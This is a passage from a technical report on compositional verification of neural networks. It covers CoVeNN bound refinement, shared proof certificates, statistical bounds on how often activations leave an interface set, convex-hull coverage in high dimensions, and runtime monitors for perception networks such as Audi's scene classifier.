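2. They checked, in parallel, that every permitted input in each of these regions gets the right advisory. With 250 neurons fixed, only the 50 in the last hidden layer can still switch.
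3. Inside each region, they computed a box of inputs. They divided the part of A outside all these boxes into pieces and checked the pieces in parallel as well.

The cases leave no gaps, because each box lies inside a region that step 2 has already covered. Some inputs fall in a region but outside its box, and the method checks them twice.

The fifth-layer pattern has a smaller role in these two proofs than the term "interface" suggests. It implies the right advisory only after strengthening, so showing that an input follows the original pattern would not have been enough. The checks in step 2 therefore verify the advisory directly from the inputs, and the pattern only determines which recorded inputs to build cases around. Only Property 1 is evidence that a mined pattern can connect two separate proofs.

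The times in the table for properties 2 and 3 also leave out some of the work, because the paper reports how long the slowest job took but not how many jobs there were or their total computing time. With enough processors to run all the jobs of each stage at once, Property 2 would take a little over 3 hours and Property 3 a little over an hour and a half. The total computing time could be far higher. In a related experiment on the same network, Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 such combinations of neuron states at an average of about a minute each, or about 60 hours on a single processor. A direct proof that runs for 5 hours on one processor might therefore use less computing time than the split version.

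Training the decision trees to find the pattern took another 4.5 minutes, or 45 seconds for each of the six layers, using 384,221 labelled inputs. Including this raises the total time for Property 1 from 7 minutes to 11.5, which is still well below 31. The training time per property falls if several properties use the same pattern, as they did here.

Reluplex is also an early verifier, and tools have improved greatly since. The saving on Property 1 shows that the method can work, but the ratio would probably differ with a current tool.

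### Repairing a box with certified bounds

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) present CoVeNN, a method that repairs failed guesses automatically. They developed it because verifiers run out of graphics memory on deep networks. CoVeNN cuts a network into several parts, encloses the values at each cut in a box, and runs an existing verifier on one part at a time.

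It chooses the cuts by rules of thumb: few values should cross each cut, cuts should come late in the network, and the parts should be as large as the verifier can handle. In residual networks, where some connections skip layers, the interface has to include every value that crosses the cut, including those carried by skip connections.

The verifier first computes a guaranteed box at each cut, starting from the input region. If the last box is tight enough to prove the property, CoVeNN stops. Otherwise it tries to tighten the boxes, in up to four rounds in the experiments. For each part except the last, a round has these steps:

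1. Search for inputs, within the box already proved for that part, that make each output neuron as small or as large as possible. The search follows gradients, as an adversarial attack would. It gives a sampled range from Ls to Us for each neuron, which is usually too narrow.
2. Choose a guess between the sampled range and the proved range, which runs from Lo to Uo. For a number F between 0 and 1, the guess is

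   L = Ls − F·(Ls − Lo), U = Us + F·(Uo − Us).

3. Select the P neurons with the widest guessed ranges and ask the verifier to prove their bounds.
4. Replace each bound with the one that the verifier certifies. If it was asked to prove z ≥ L and can only guarantee that z − L is at least −0.3, the new lower bound is L − 0.3.

After each round, the verifier tries the last part of the network again with the tightened box.

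Suppose the first pass uses interval arithmetic on the narrow region, with the cut at the second hidden layer. It gives c between 0 and 2 and d between 0 and 0.04, which is too loose to prove the property. In the five recordings, c is at least 0.31 and d is 0. With F = 0.5, the guess is c ≥ 0.155 and d ≤ 0.02. A verifier with linear bounds finds that c − 0.155 can be as low as −0.135, so the guess about c is false, and CoVeNN loosens it to c ≥ 0.02. The guess about d holds with 0.02 to spare, so CoVeNN tightens it to d = 0. The suffix proof now succeeds because y1 − y2 is at least 0.04.

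A gradient search would have found the input (1, 0.4), which gives the true minimum of c, so these recordings are worse than those CoVeNN would normally use. The result is the same because step 4 corrects the guess.

The final bound need not depend on the guess. If a verifier certifies z − L ≥ l, it has proved z ≥ L + l, and a verifier that only propagates bounds would get the same L + l for any L. The guess matters more to verifiers that split cases, because they can stop once they have proved the requested bound. An unrealistic guess may make them run until they time out, which is a good reason to leave some room around the sampled values, as CoVeNN does through F.

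The worked example in the submitted version of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* does not follow this formula. It uses sampled ranges [−2, 2] and [−4, 4] and proved ranges [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. With F = 0.5, the formula gives [−3.5, 3.5] and [−7, 7], but the example has [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. Duong and colleagues repeat the example's numbers in their conference slides. The error affects only the illustration, since any guess would be safe to use.

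The soundness theorem states that if the underlying verifier is sound, any property CoVeNN reports as holding does hold. Every box that CoVeNN relies on consists of bounds certified for all values in the box before it. A permitted input therefore produces a value in the first box, which the next part of the network maps into the second, and so on to the required outputs. If an earlier box is tightened, the later bounds remain valid because they were proved for a larger set of values.

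CoVeNN is not guaranteed to prove a property that holds. It either proves the property or returns an inconclusive result. On the wide region, the result would be inconclusive however many rounds CoVeNN ran, because the property is false there. The result would also be inconclusive on the narrow region if the cut were at the first hidden layer, where no box works.

### What CoVeNN gains from refinement

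The evaluation used four residual image classifiers and three variational autoencoders, with 20 robustness properties for each network. Every tool had an hour per problem and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows how many of the 20 properties were proved for each network.

| Network | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | The same without refinement | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
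| VAE_BASE | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE_WIDE | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE_DEEP | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET6 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| RESNET12 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET18 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET36 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 140 | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The breakdown by network and the total for α,β-CROWN come from the submitted version. The totals of 95, 45 and 14 also appear in the slides, and the published abstract describes the gain as nearly sevenfold, which matches the ratio of 95 to 14.

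CoVeNN proved 81 more properties than NeuralSAT alone. It proved 31 of those without any guessing, just by cutting the network and computing a guaranteed box at the cut. Refinement added the other 50, of which 41 were on the autoencoders and none were on RESNET6, RESNET12 or RESNET36. CoVeNN never cut RESNET6, so there was no interface to refine. On the other two, refinement ran for some problems but produced no more proofs.

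Slightly tighter boxes can be enough for a proof to succeed. On VAE_BASE, refinement tightened about 91% of the neurons and reduced their ranges by about 31%. On RESNET18, it tightened only 6% of the neurons, by about 5%, and still doubled the number of proofs from 9 to 18. The amount of tightening is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. Which neurons have loose bounds presumably matters more, but CoVeNN selects neurons to refine by the width of their ranges, without considering their effect on the output.

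The number of neurons selected per round, P, affects how many properties CoVeNN proves. It proved 83 with P = 64 and 95 with P = 128, but only 91 or 92 with P = 256, because checking the additional bounds used up the time. Changing F between 1/3 and 1/2 altered the total by one, which is consistent with step 4 correcting a poor guess.

The comparison mostly measures the effect of limited GPU memory. On smaller residual networks that fit on the GPU, CoVeNN proved almost exactly as many properties as the verifiers did alone, so cutting the network did not make the proofs more precise. The verifiers might do much better on a GPU with more memory. Running them on a CPU was not practical, because either the operating system killed the process or a single pass took more than half an hour.

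With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved 59 properties. The shortfall was on two of the autoencoders, and the submission attributes it to limited support for one type of layer. Results on the residual networks were nearly the same as with NeuralSAT. CoVeNN doesn't use counterexamples from failed suffix proofs, though these counterexamples could show which bounds most need tightening.

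### Covering the region with samples

If no verifier can analyse the prefix g, one can still in principle prove containment from samples and a Lipschitz constant L for g. With this constant, changing every input coordinate by at most r changes every cut-layer value by at most L·r. Suppose every permitted input x lies within r of some sample x′ in every coordinate. Then each coordinate of g(x) differs from that of g(x′) by at most L·r, so the recorded box, enlarged by L·r on every side, contains g(x) for every permitted x.

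The engineer has to compute L from the weights, because the largest rate of change seen in the data is only a lower bound. The steepest place may lie between the samples. For a simple upper bound, the engineer can find the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any neuron in each layer and multiply these sums across layers. ReLUs can be ignored because they do not increase differences. In the running network, the sums are 2 for the first layer and 0.7 for the second, which gives L = 1.4 for a cut at the second layer. The true constant is 1, and the excess tends to grow with depth.

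To cover the narrow region with r = 0.01, the engineer can divide it into squares of side 0.02 and sample the centre of each, which takes 100 × 70 = 7,000 samples. The smallest recorded c is 0.03, at (1.01, 0.39), and d is 0 at every sample. Enlarging the box by 1.4 × 0.01 = 0.014 gives c ≥ 0.016 and d ≤ 0.014. Since c still exceeds d, the property holds on the whole region.

Interval arithmetic can prove the same thing by splitting the range of x1, from 1 to 3, into four slices at 1.09, 1.3 and 1.8. The covering argument uses one worst-case rate of change and one spacing for the whole region, so the difficult corner at (1, 0.4) determines how finely it must sample everywhere else. A verifier that splits cases can use wider slices where the margin is larger.

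The number of samples explodes with the number of inputs. For a region of width w in each of n input dimensions, a grid of this kind needs about

(w / 2r)^n samples.

If the suffix proof tolerates an enlargement of at most m, then r can be at most m/L, and the count becomes (w·L / 2m)^n. Halving m multiplies the count by 2^n. At 100 samples per dimension, a network with five inputs needs 10 billion samples. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and even two samples per pixel would require 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Two samples per pixel is also very coarse, because r is then a quarter of each pixel's range.

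A dataset of 60,000 images therefore cannot cover a region of this kind, for any network. Cheng's boxes with a margin Δ use local bounds that are usually much tighter than L·r, but almost all of the region lies further than Δ from any training image. With so few samples, only a probabilistic statement is possible.

### One set for many queries

The methods so far prove containment for one input region. Some applications require verifying hundreds of small regions on the same network. For instance, to prove that no 2 × 2 patch anywhere on a 28 × 28 image can change its classification, existing methods verify each of the 729 positions separately.

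Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, save time by reusing one suffix proof for many such regions. They store a box of hidden-layer values for which they have proved sufficiency. They call this box a template, which is an interface set in this report's terms. For each new region, the verifier over-approximates the values it can produce at that layer. If this over-approximation lies inside the stored box, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

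The verifier checks containment in the stored box for each region, and if a check fails, it returns to the ordinary proof. The method therefore doesn't have to assume that the box contains every value that might occur. This is why the soundness theorem requires only that the verifier is sound and that every value in the box leads to the required output. With the verifiers used in the paper, the method also proves everything that the same verifier would have proved without it.

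Fischer and colleagues build each stored box from an earlier proof. They search for the largest ε such that the verifier can prove the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by at most ε. They then take that proof's over-approximation at the chosen layer and draw a box around it. The box may include unsafe values that the over-approximation left out, so they shrink it until the suffix proof succeeds.

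The theorem does not depend on this construction, and a box around recorded activations works just as well once it has passed the suffix check. In the running network, the first-layer box around the five recordings is not a valid interface for the narrow region, but it can still shorten proofs for some smaller regions. If each input varies by up to 0.1 around (2, 0), a and b both stay between 1.8 and 2.2, which is inside the box, so the verifier does not need to analyse the second layer. If x1 is in [1, 1.2] and x2 is in [0.2, 0.4], a can be as low as 0.6, which is outside the box, so the verifier has to complete the proof in the usual way.

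A patch can change a few pixels completely, while an ε-bounded perturbation can change every pixel slightly, so neither input region contains the other. Deeper in the network, however, the box computed for the ε-bounded perturbation often contains the one for the patch. Fischer and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust. For images that the verifier could prove robust at ε = 0.1, the box from that proof contained the box for a random 2 × 2 patch in 61% of cases at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

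They suggest that the increase occurs because over-approximations become looser at every layer, which makes one more likely to contain another, and because networks tend to map similar images to increasingly similar activations. However, looser boxes are also more likely to fail the suffix proof.

A later layer gives more matches but saves less work on each one. Suppose a network has seven layers that take equally long to analyse, and 80% of the regions match at layer 2. The average region then needs 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 layers of analysis, so the work falls by a factor of 2.3, before counting the time to build and check the stored box. If 90% match at layer 5, the average is 5.2 layers and the factor is about 1.3.

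Matching is also harder in convolutional networks, where each early neuron depends on a small part of the image. If a neuron has a fixed value throughout the stored box, the box cannot contain any region in which that neuron varies. Fischer and colleagues therefore expect matches mainly in later layers, after the network has combined information from across the image. Boxes built from recordings have the same weakness when a neuron takes the same value in every recording. Adding a small margin around each range would help only if the suffix proof still passes.

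## What sampling guarantees, and what it leaves out

If a verifier cannot analyse the prefix, and the input region has too many dimensions to cover with samples, an engineer can still bound how often cut-layer values will fall outside S. The bound assumes that the recorded inputs and all later ones are independent draws from one probability distribution, such as that of the images a camera takes in ordinary traffic. An input misses S if its cut-layer values lie outside S. The miss probability is the chance that a new draw misses S, and coverage is 1 minus that probability.

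The same approach works for input classes such as "roads bending right", because it needs only examples of the class.

### Counting the recordings that set the bounds

Let n now be the number of recordings and m the number of linear measurements in the template. A box uses one measurement per neuron. The engineer takes the smallest and largest recorded value of each measurement, which gives 2m bounds.

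Consider n + 1 draws, of which one is the new input and the rest are the recordings. The new input misses only if its value for some measurement is larger than all the others or smaller than all the others. For each measurement, at most one draw can be strictly the largest and at most one strictly the smallest. At most 2m of the n + 1 draws would therefore miss a set built from the remaining n. The new input is equally likely to be any of the draws, so on average it misses with probability at most

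2m / (n + 1).

The argument needs only exchangeability, which means every ordering of the n + 1 draws is equally likely. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable. The table gives the result for 10,000 recordings.

| Set | Bounds | Average miss probability, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Box over 5 neurons | 10 | 0.1% |
| Box over 40 neurons | 80 | 0.8% |
| The same with differences of adjacent neurons | 158 | 1.6% |
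| Octagon over 40 neurons | 3,200 | 32% |
| Box over 256 neurons | 512 | 5.1% |

For an octagon over 256 neurons, the bound on the probability of a miss exceeds 100%, so it is useless. The half-plane that limits a − 0.4b in the running network has only one inequality, so it misses with probability at most 0.01%.

The bound is often pessimistic. A ReLU neuron that is off for many inputs outputs its minimum, zero, on all of them, so no single draw is strictly the smallest. If this is true of all 256 neurons, the last figure in the table falls to about 2.6%.

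Calafiore (2026) proves a more general version in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*. If at most κ recordings determine the set, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, the average miss probability is at most κ/(n + 1). Recordings that the engineer deliberately leaves out also count toward κ. If a fixed rule discards the ten recordings with the largest total activation before the engineer builds the 5-neuron box, the bound doubles to 20/10,001, or 0.2%.

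The argument fails if the recordings are clustered, because the k-means centres depend on every recording. An engineer can avoid this by clustering half of the data, fixing the resulting regions, and drawing the boxes around the other half. With k regions, at most 2mk recordings then determine the set. A similar problem arises if the engineer adds a direction to the template after seeing which recordings make the suffix proof fail.

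The bound also requires that the network not depend on the recordings. Training adjusts the weights to the training images, so the activations these images produce may differ systematically from those of new images. The Audi study and the MNIST patterns both used training images, so the bound does not strictly apply to either.

### The same count for on/off patterns

A new input falls outside the smallest on/off pattern that fits all n recordings only if some neuron's state differs from its state in every recording. For each neuron, at most one of the n + 1 draws (the recordings plus the new input) can differ from all the others, and the new input is no more likely than any other draw to be that one. A pattern over d neurons therefore excludes a new input with probability at most d/(n + 1), averaged over random choices of recordings.

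MNIST has 6,742 training images of the digit 1. Geng and colleagues used patterns that span all the hidden layers of networks with 1,024 and 1,536 hidden neurons. The bound is therefore about 15% for the smaller network and 23% for the larger. In their test, 11 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, just under 1%, did not match the pattern.

The gap is large because the bound allows for every neuron having one image that is the sole exception, meaning the neuron is on for that image and off for all the others, or the reverse. A neuron that is on for half the images has no such exception, and neither does one that is always off. If a miss rate of 1% is typical, only about 65 of the 6,742 training images are the sole exception on some neuron. The engineer can count these images, and their share of the recordings estimates the miss probability better than d/(n + 1) does.

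### From an average to a confidence level

These bounds average over the recordings as well as the new input, but an engineer has only one set of recordings, which may be unrepresentative. Scenario optimization, a theory of optimization problems with randomly sampled constraints, gives a statement about that particular set. To apply it, we can describe the box as the solution of a convex problem: choose 2m endpoints that minimize the total width while keeping every recording inside.

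O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, review the main theorem. If the problem has D unknowns and the n recordings are independent, the probability of getting a set that misses more than a share ε of new inputs is at most

Σ C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to D − 1.

This is the chance of fewer than D heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For 10,000 recordings, it gives these limits on the miss probability.

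| Box | On average | With 95% confidence | With 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 neurons | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.33% |
| 256 neurons | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

High confidence therefore requires few extra recordings, while extra neurons require many. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a simpler but looser rule, in which β is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample:

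n ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + D).

The rule requires about 4,800 recordings for 5 neurons and about 105,000 for 256, with a miss probability of 1% and β of one in a million. The same theorem covers on/off patterns if we write 1 for on and 0 for off, because the smallest pattern is then the smallest box around lists of zeros and ones.

A fresh test set gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of neurons. The engineer first fixes S, by any method, and then draws k new inputs. If the miss probability were ε, the activations of all k inputs would fall in S with probability (1 − ε)^k. This is 5% when ε is about 3/k, so if none of the k inputs misses, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is at most 3/k. With 3,000 test inputs, the limit is 0.1%, whether S is a box, a hull or a union of clusters.

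A similar calculation applies if some inputs miss. With 11 misses among 1,135 images of the digit 1, the pattern's miss probability is at most 1.6% with 95% confidence, far below the 15% or 23% that counting neurons gives. But if the engineer enlarges the set to include those 11 images, they no longer count as a fresh test.

**Conformal calibration** uses fresh inputs to choose the size of the set. The engineer fixes a family of nested sets, such as the first-layer box around the five recordings, enlarged by a margin t on every side. Each of k calibration inputs is scored by the smallest t for which the box contains its values. Setting t to the largest score gives an average miss probability of at most 1/(k + 1). If the engineer ignores the r largest scores and sets t to the largest remaining one, the bound is (r + 1)/(k + 1). Neither bound depends on the number of neurons, because the calibration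 data determine only t.

O'Sullivan and colleagues show that choosing this number is itself a scenario problem with one unknown. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies scenario guarantees to zonotope-shaped prediction sets, which can be slanted as well as stretched.

A calibrated set can still fail the suffix proof. The enlarged first-layer box stays safe only while the margin t is below about 0.128. If inputs are spread evenly over the narrow region, the box at that margin still misses 12% of them. Reducing misses to 5% takes a margin of about 0.31, and the box then contains unsafe values. More calibration data won't fix this, so the engineer needs a family of sets with a better shape, such as half-planes that limit a − 0.4b.

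| Guarantee | What it requires | What the probability covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2m/(n + 1) or d/(n + 1) | exchangeable inputs; template and network fixed beforehand | recordings and new input together |
| Scenario bound | independent inputs; a convex fitting problem | ε covers the new input; β covers the recordings |
| No misses in k tests | independent inputs; S fixed before the test | 3/k covers the new input; 95% covers the test inputs |
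| Conformal, average | exchangeable inputs; family of sets fixed beforehand | calibration inputs and new input together |
| Conformal, high confidence | independent inputs; family of sets fixed beforehand | the miss probability covers the new input; the confidence covers the calibration inputs |

### Why a convex hull misses almost everything

A convex hull amounts to a template with every possible direction, so counting bounds gives no limit on its miss probability. An identity that Bradley Efron published in 1965 takes the place of the count. A new point lies outside the hull of n recordings exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the new one, so

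expected miss probability with n recordings = expected number of vertices among n + 1 points / (n + 1).

Brunel (2017), in *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities*, states this result for any distribution. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) extends the reasoning to several new points, which all land in the hull of the original sample exactly when none of them is a vertex of the hull of the original and new points together.

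With two neurons, few of the sampled points are vertices of the convex hull. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) shows that the hull of n points drawn uniformly from a disk has, on average, at most on the order of n^(1/3) vertices, and that for a convex polygon the bound is on the order of log n. Inputs drawn uniformly from the narrow region fill a tilted rectangle at the first hidden layer, so the hull's miss probability at that layer shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

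The missed share shrinks much more slowly when there are more neurons. For a bounded density in d dimensions, Brunel's upper bound on the missed share shrinks like n^(−2/(d+1)), and for points spread evenly over a ball, the missed share itself shrinks at this rate. At that rate, halving it takes about 3 times as many recordings in two dimensions, 8 times as many in five, and 1.5 million times as many in forty.

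The reason is that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, an intuition given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). In 40 dimensions, more than half the volume lies beyond 98% of the radius. A plane through a point that far out, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off less than 10⁻²⁸ of the volume. All the other recordings therefore almost certainly lie on the centre's side of the plane, which makes the point a vertex.

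Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved a limit theorem of this kind in 1988. According to the version quoted in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, when d is large, a new point from the ball almost never lands in the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d recordings. This threshold is about 26,000 for 40 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100, though a limit theorem is only a rough guide for any particular d.

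Activations do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and his co-authors also measured real activations. They took the 512 values that ResNet18, a pretrained image network, computes for each image, selected some of those values at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | 10 values | 20 values | 30 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
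| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

On the CIFAR images with 30 values, the hull covered almost no test images. A box around the same recordings would miss at most 0.12% of them on average.

Sampling may require a very large number of recordings even if real images vary in only a few ways, so that their activations lie on a thin curved surface. When Balestriero and colleagues tested points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. Once there are more neurons than recordings, the hull is itself flat, and a new point almost never lies in it, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

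Researchers disagree about whether learned features avoid the problem. Bonnasse-Gahot found most test samples inside the hull, using features that an autoencoder had compressed to a few dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull even in a learned 64-dimensional feature space. The two findings are compatible, since coverage in the table collapses somewhere between 10 and 30 dimensions.

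For an interface, it also matters how far outside the hull a point falls. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), test images lie much closer to the hull of the training images than they would if all the pixel values were shuffled at random. A slightly enlarged hull may therefore cover most of the points the exact hull misses.

### Calibrated hulls for segmentation networks

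In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) enlarge a hull in this way to analyse semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. They ask which pixels keep their class after a perturbation such as darkening part of the image. One of their networks outputs 8.3 million scores per image, far too many for a bound that grows with the number of measurements.

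1. They run the network on up to 4,000 randomly perturbed images, compress the scores to the few directions in which they vary most, and take the convex hull.
2. They perturb the image in 8,000 further random ways. For each result, they find a nearby point of the hull and record the error in every score.
3. They divide each error by a typical size for that score and keep the largest ratio, which gives one number per perturbed image.
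4. They take the second-largest of the 8,000 numbers as a threshold and enlarge the hull by a box of the corresponding size.

With 99.7% confidence, the resulting set contains the scores of a new random perturbation with probability at least 99.9%. The coin-toss formula gives the same confidence, because if the miss probability is 0.1%, the chance of fewer than two misses in 8,000 draws is about 0.3%. The analysis took about 18 minutes per image for the largest output and less than 10 minutes for two other networks.

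In an earlier paper, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, the same group trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one. They bounded the small network's outputs with a verifier and used conformal calibration to cover the difference between the two networks. Hashemi and colleagues report that this version ran out of time or memory on their larger perturbations because the verifier could not handle so many input dimensions. The hull does not need a verifier for this step because its definition bounds the approximation.

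Both methods enclose a network's final scores, but the same construction could produce an interface set because the prefix of a network is also a network. The hull would add as many as 4,000 unknowns to the suffix proof, and the box would add one more per neuron. All of these unknowns would be continuous. A verifier would still have to check whether the suffix behaves correctly on the whole enlarged set, which the segmentation method never requires.

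### Missing the set and violating the property

An input can miss S without making the network fail. Among inputs that miss the first-layer box, the network is wrong on none in the narrow region and just under a quarter in the wide one. Once a suffix proof exists, the miss probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure, but the bound may be very loose.

An engineer who only wants to bound the probability of failure does not need an interface. If the whole network produces no wrong output on k random inputs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails with probability at most 3/k. Testing 30 random inputs from the wide region would reveal the failure with a probability of about 95%. The five recorded inputs did not reveal it, but they were not drawn at random from that region.

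Unlike these limits, the suffix proof does not depend on the distribution. Sampling only estimates how many inputs the proof covers.

### Rare and deliberately chosen inputs

A proof of containment covers every input in A, but a small miss probability allows A to contain inputs outside S. At a miss probability of 0.1%, a camera that processes a million images a day produces about 1,000 misses daily. The missed inputs may be rare ones that matter most, such as an overturned lorry on a motorway.

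An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, not at random. Geng and colleagues show an altered image of a 1 that their network classifies as an 8. This image does not follow the verified pattern for 1, so the proof for that pattern remains correct but does not apply to it. Coverage measured only on ordinary images would be the same whether or not such attacks existed.

Sampling evenly from A does not solve the problem, because a set of bad inputs can be wide in every dimension and still fill a negligible fraction of A's volume. Suppose A is a 784-dimensional box of images and the network fails on a smaller box inside it, 90% as wide in every pixel. The smaller box fills about 10⁻³⁶ of A's volume, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it. A gradient search, like the one CoVeNN uses, has a better chance of finding it, but a failed search does not bound the miss probability.

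Hashemi and colleagues compare their approach with randomized smoothing, which certifies a modified network that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. On photographs of city streets, two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of the pixels undecided, depending on the settings, while a conformal box left less than 0.08%. The smoothing guarantee covers every perturbation within a given distance, but the conformal guarantee covers a perturbation drawn uniformly at random from that range, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method would protect better against an attacker. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge the difference in guarantees and leave worst-case distributions to future work.

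### Video frames and changing conditions

Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from one drive carry far less information than 10,000 independent images. If the engineer randomly splits frames from the same drives into a fitting set and a test set, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the fitting set. The test may then show no misses even if a new drive would produce many.

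The counting argument still works if we apply it to whole drives. Suppose N drives are exchangeable and we build a box over m neurons from all their frames. A new drive contains a miss only if it holds the strictly largest or smallest value of some neuron among all N + 1 drives, so the probability of a miss is at most 2m/(N + 1). With 100 drives and 5 neurons, the limit is about 10%. This bound is stronger than one for single frames because it covers every frame of the new drive, but the sample size is 100 however many frames each drive contains. Calafiore likewise says that his results cover repeated runs of a system but not dependent time series. The Audi images all come from one stretch of motorway, so the number of frames would be a misleading sample size.

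Conditions may also change after the engineer collects the data. If no kind of input becomes more than ρ times as common, the miss probability grows by at most a factor of ρ. For example, suppose night images increase from 1% of inputs to 20% and nothing else changes. A miss probability of 0.1% would rise to 2% if all the misses occurred at night. If snow appears only after data collection, ρ is infinite and there is no bound, even with more recordings from the old conditions.

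In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers write such conditions into the specification of an interface between components. Their list includes sensor quality, environmental conditions and distribution shift, and they suggest that a component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. They note that these specifications guarantee nothing by themselves. For an empirical interface, a useful specification would at least state where the recordings came from, how many independent drives or sites they cover, and the resulting limit on the miss probability.

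### Several cuts

If the argument needs the sets at several cuts all at once, their miss probabilities add up. Calafiore shows that with limits of ε₁, ε₂ and so on at each cut, an input misses at least one set with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + …. The chances that an unlucky sample makes a limit wrong add up in the same way. Four cuts with a limit of 0.1% each, at 99% confidence, give a joint limit of 0.4% at 96% confidence. The cuts need not be independent. In the Audi study, the probabilities that the classifier wrongly rejects an image and that the image's activations leave the polyhedron add up for the same reason.

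The engineer can often avoid summing the miss probabilities. If a verifier has proved that the network maps the first set into the second, the second into the third, and so on to the required outputs, only the miss probability at the first cut counts, because only that containment is empirical. If there are no proofs between the cuts but the last set passes sufficiency, only misses at the last cut matter. Misses at several cuts matter when a single proof uses restrictions at those layers together, as with patterns that span the whole network. Even then, the engineer can avoid the sum by measuring the joint miss probability on a fresh test set, counting an input as a miss if its activations fall outside at least one of the sets. With no misses in k inputs, the limit is again 3/k, regardless of the number of cuts.

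## Checking or enforcing the interface in operation

A runtime monitor identifies the inputs whose activations fall outside S, whereas sampling only bounds how often this will happen. During operation, the monitor checks whether each input's cut-layer values lie in S and raises an alarm if they do not.

### What an accepted input guarantees

With a monitor in place, the engineer no longer needs to prove containment. If S passes sufficiency and the monitor tests exactly that set, the network's output lies in B for every input the monitor accepts, including inputs of a kind that never occurred in the data and inputs chosen by an attacker who knows how the monitor works. In the running example, the input (0.8, −0.8) lies outside both the narrow and the wide region. It produces (1.6, 0), which is inside the first-layer box around the five recordings, so the suffix proof covers it.

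The same box rejects (1, 1), which produces (0, 2) and violates the property. It also rejects (1, 0.4), which produces (0.6, 1.4) and satisfies it. In both cases the monitor detects only that a is below 1.3, so an alarm means only that the proof does not apply.

The monitor can reject some values just inside S without harming the guarantee, but it must not accept any outside S. If it rounds values to the nearest 0.1 before testing them, a = 1.26 becomes 1.3 and passes, even if 1.26 is outside S. The engineer can allow for this by moving the monitor's bounds inward, or by proving sufficiency for a box that is half a rounding step larger on every side.

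If a hardware fault corrupts a weight in the prefix, the guarantee still holds for inputs the monitor accepts, because the suffix proof does not depend on how the cut-layer values were computed. But a corrupted weight in the suffix invalidates the proof, and a monitor at the cut cannot detect it.

For some properties, it is enough to check whether the network's output, which it computes anyway, lies in B. In the running example, this only requires comparing y1 with y2. The check is equivalent to monitoring h⁻¹(B), the largest set that passes sufficiency, and it accepts (1, 0.4) but still rejects (1, 1). A monitor at the cut layer justifies its false alarms only if it adds something to this check. It can raise an alarm before the suffix has run, and it can flag an unusual input whose output looks normal. It is also useful when the required result can't be checked at the time, for example when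 B describes where a vehicle will be several seconds later, in a proof whose suffix includes the controller and a model of the vehicle.

In the Audi study, a monitor does not correct the scene classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a right-hand bend, the activations may still lie inside the polyhedron, and the network could then suggest the far left without triggering an alarm. Cheng and colleagues still recommend monitoring, even without a proof, because unusual values near the output can reveal gaps in the training data or show that the car is outside the conditions it was designed for.

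### Rejected inputs and the fallback

When the monitor rejects an input, the system needs a fallback response. Henzinger and colleagues replace the network's answer with "do not know". For cars, Cheng suggests switching off some functions or driving more cautiously. Neither the suffix proof nor the monitor shows whether such a response is safe. Braking, for instance, may be dangerous on a motorway with traffic close behind. Audi's network is a backup for another system, so handing control to that system may not be an option.

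The alarm rate determines how often the fallback is needed. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, cite an estimate that a self-driving car must process one image every 33 milliseconds. At that speed, an alarm rate of 1% means an alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. Cheng considers this rate unacceptable for driving. The alarms would probably come in bursts because consecutive frames are similar, and a long burst may be harder to handle than the same number of isolated alarms.

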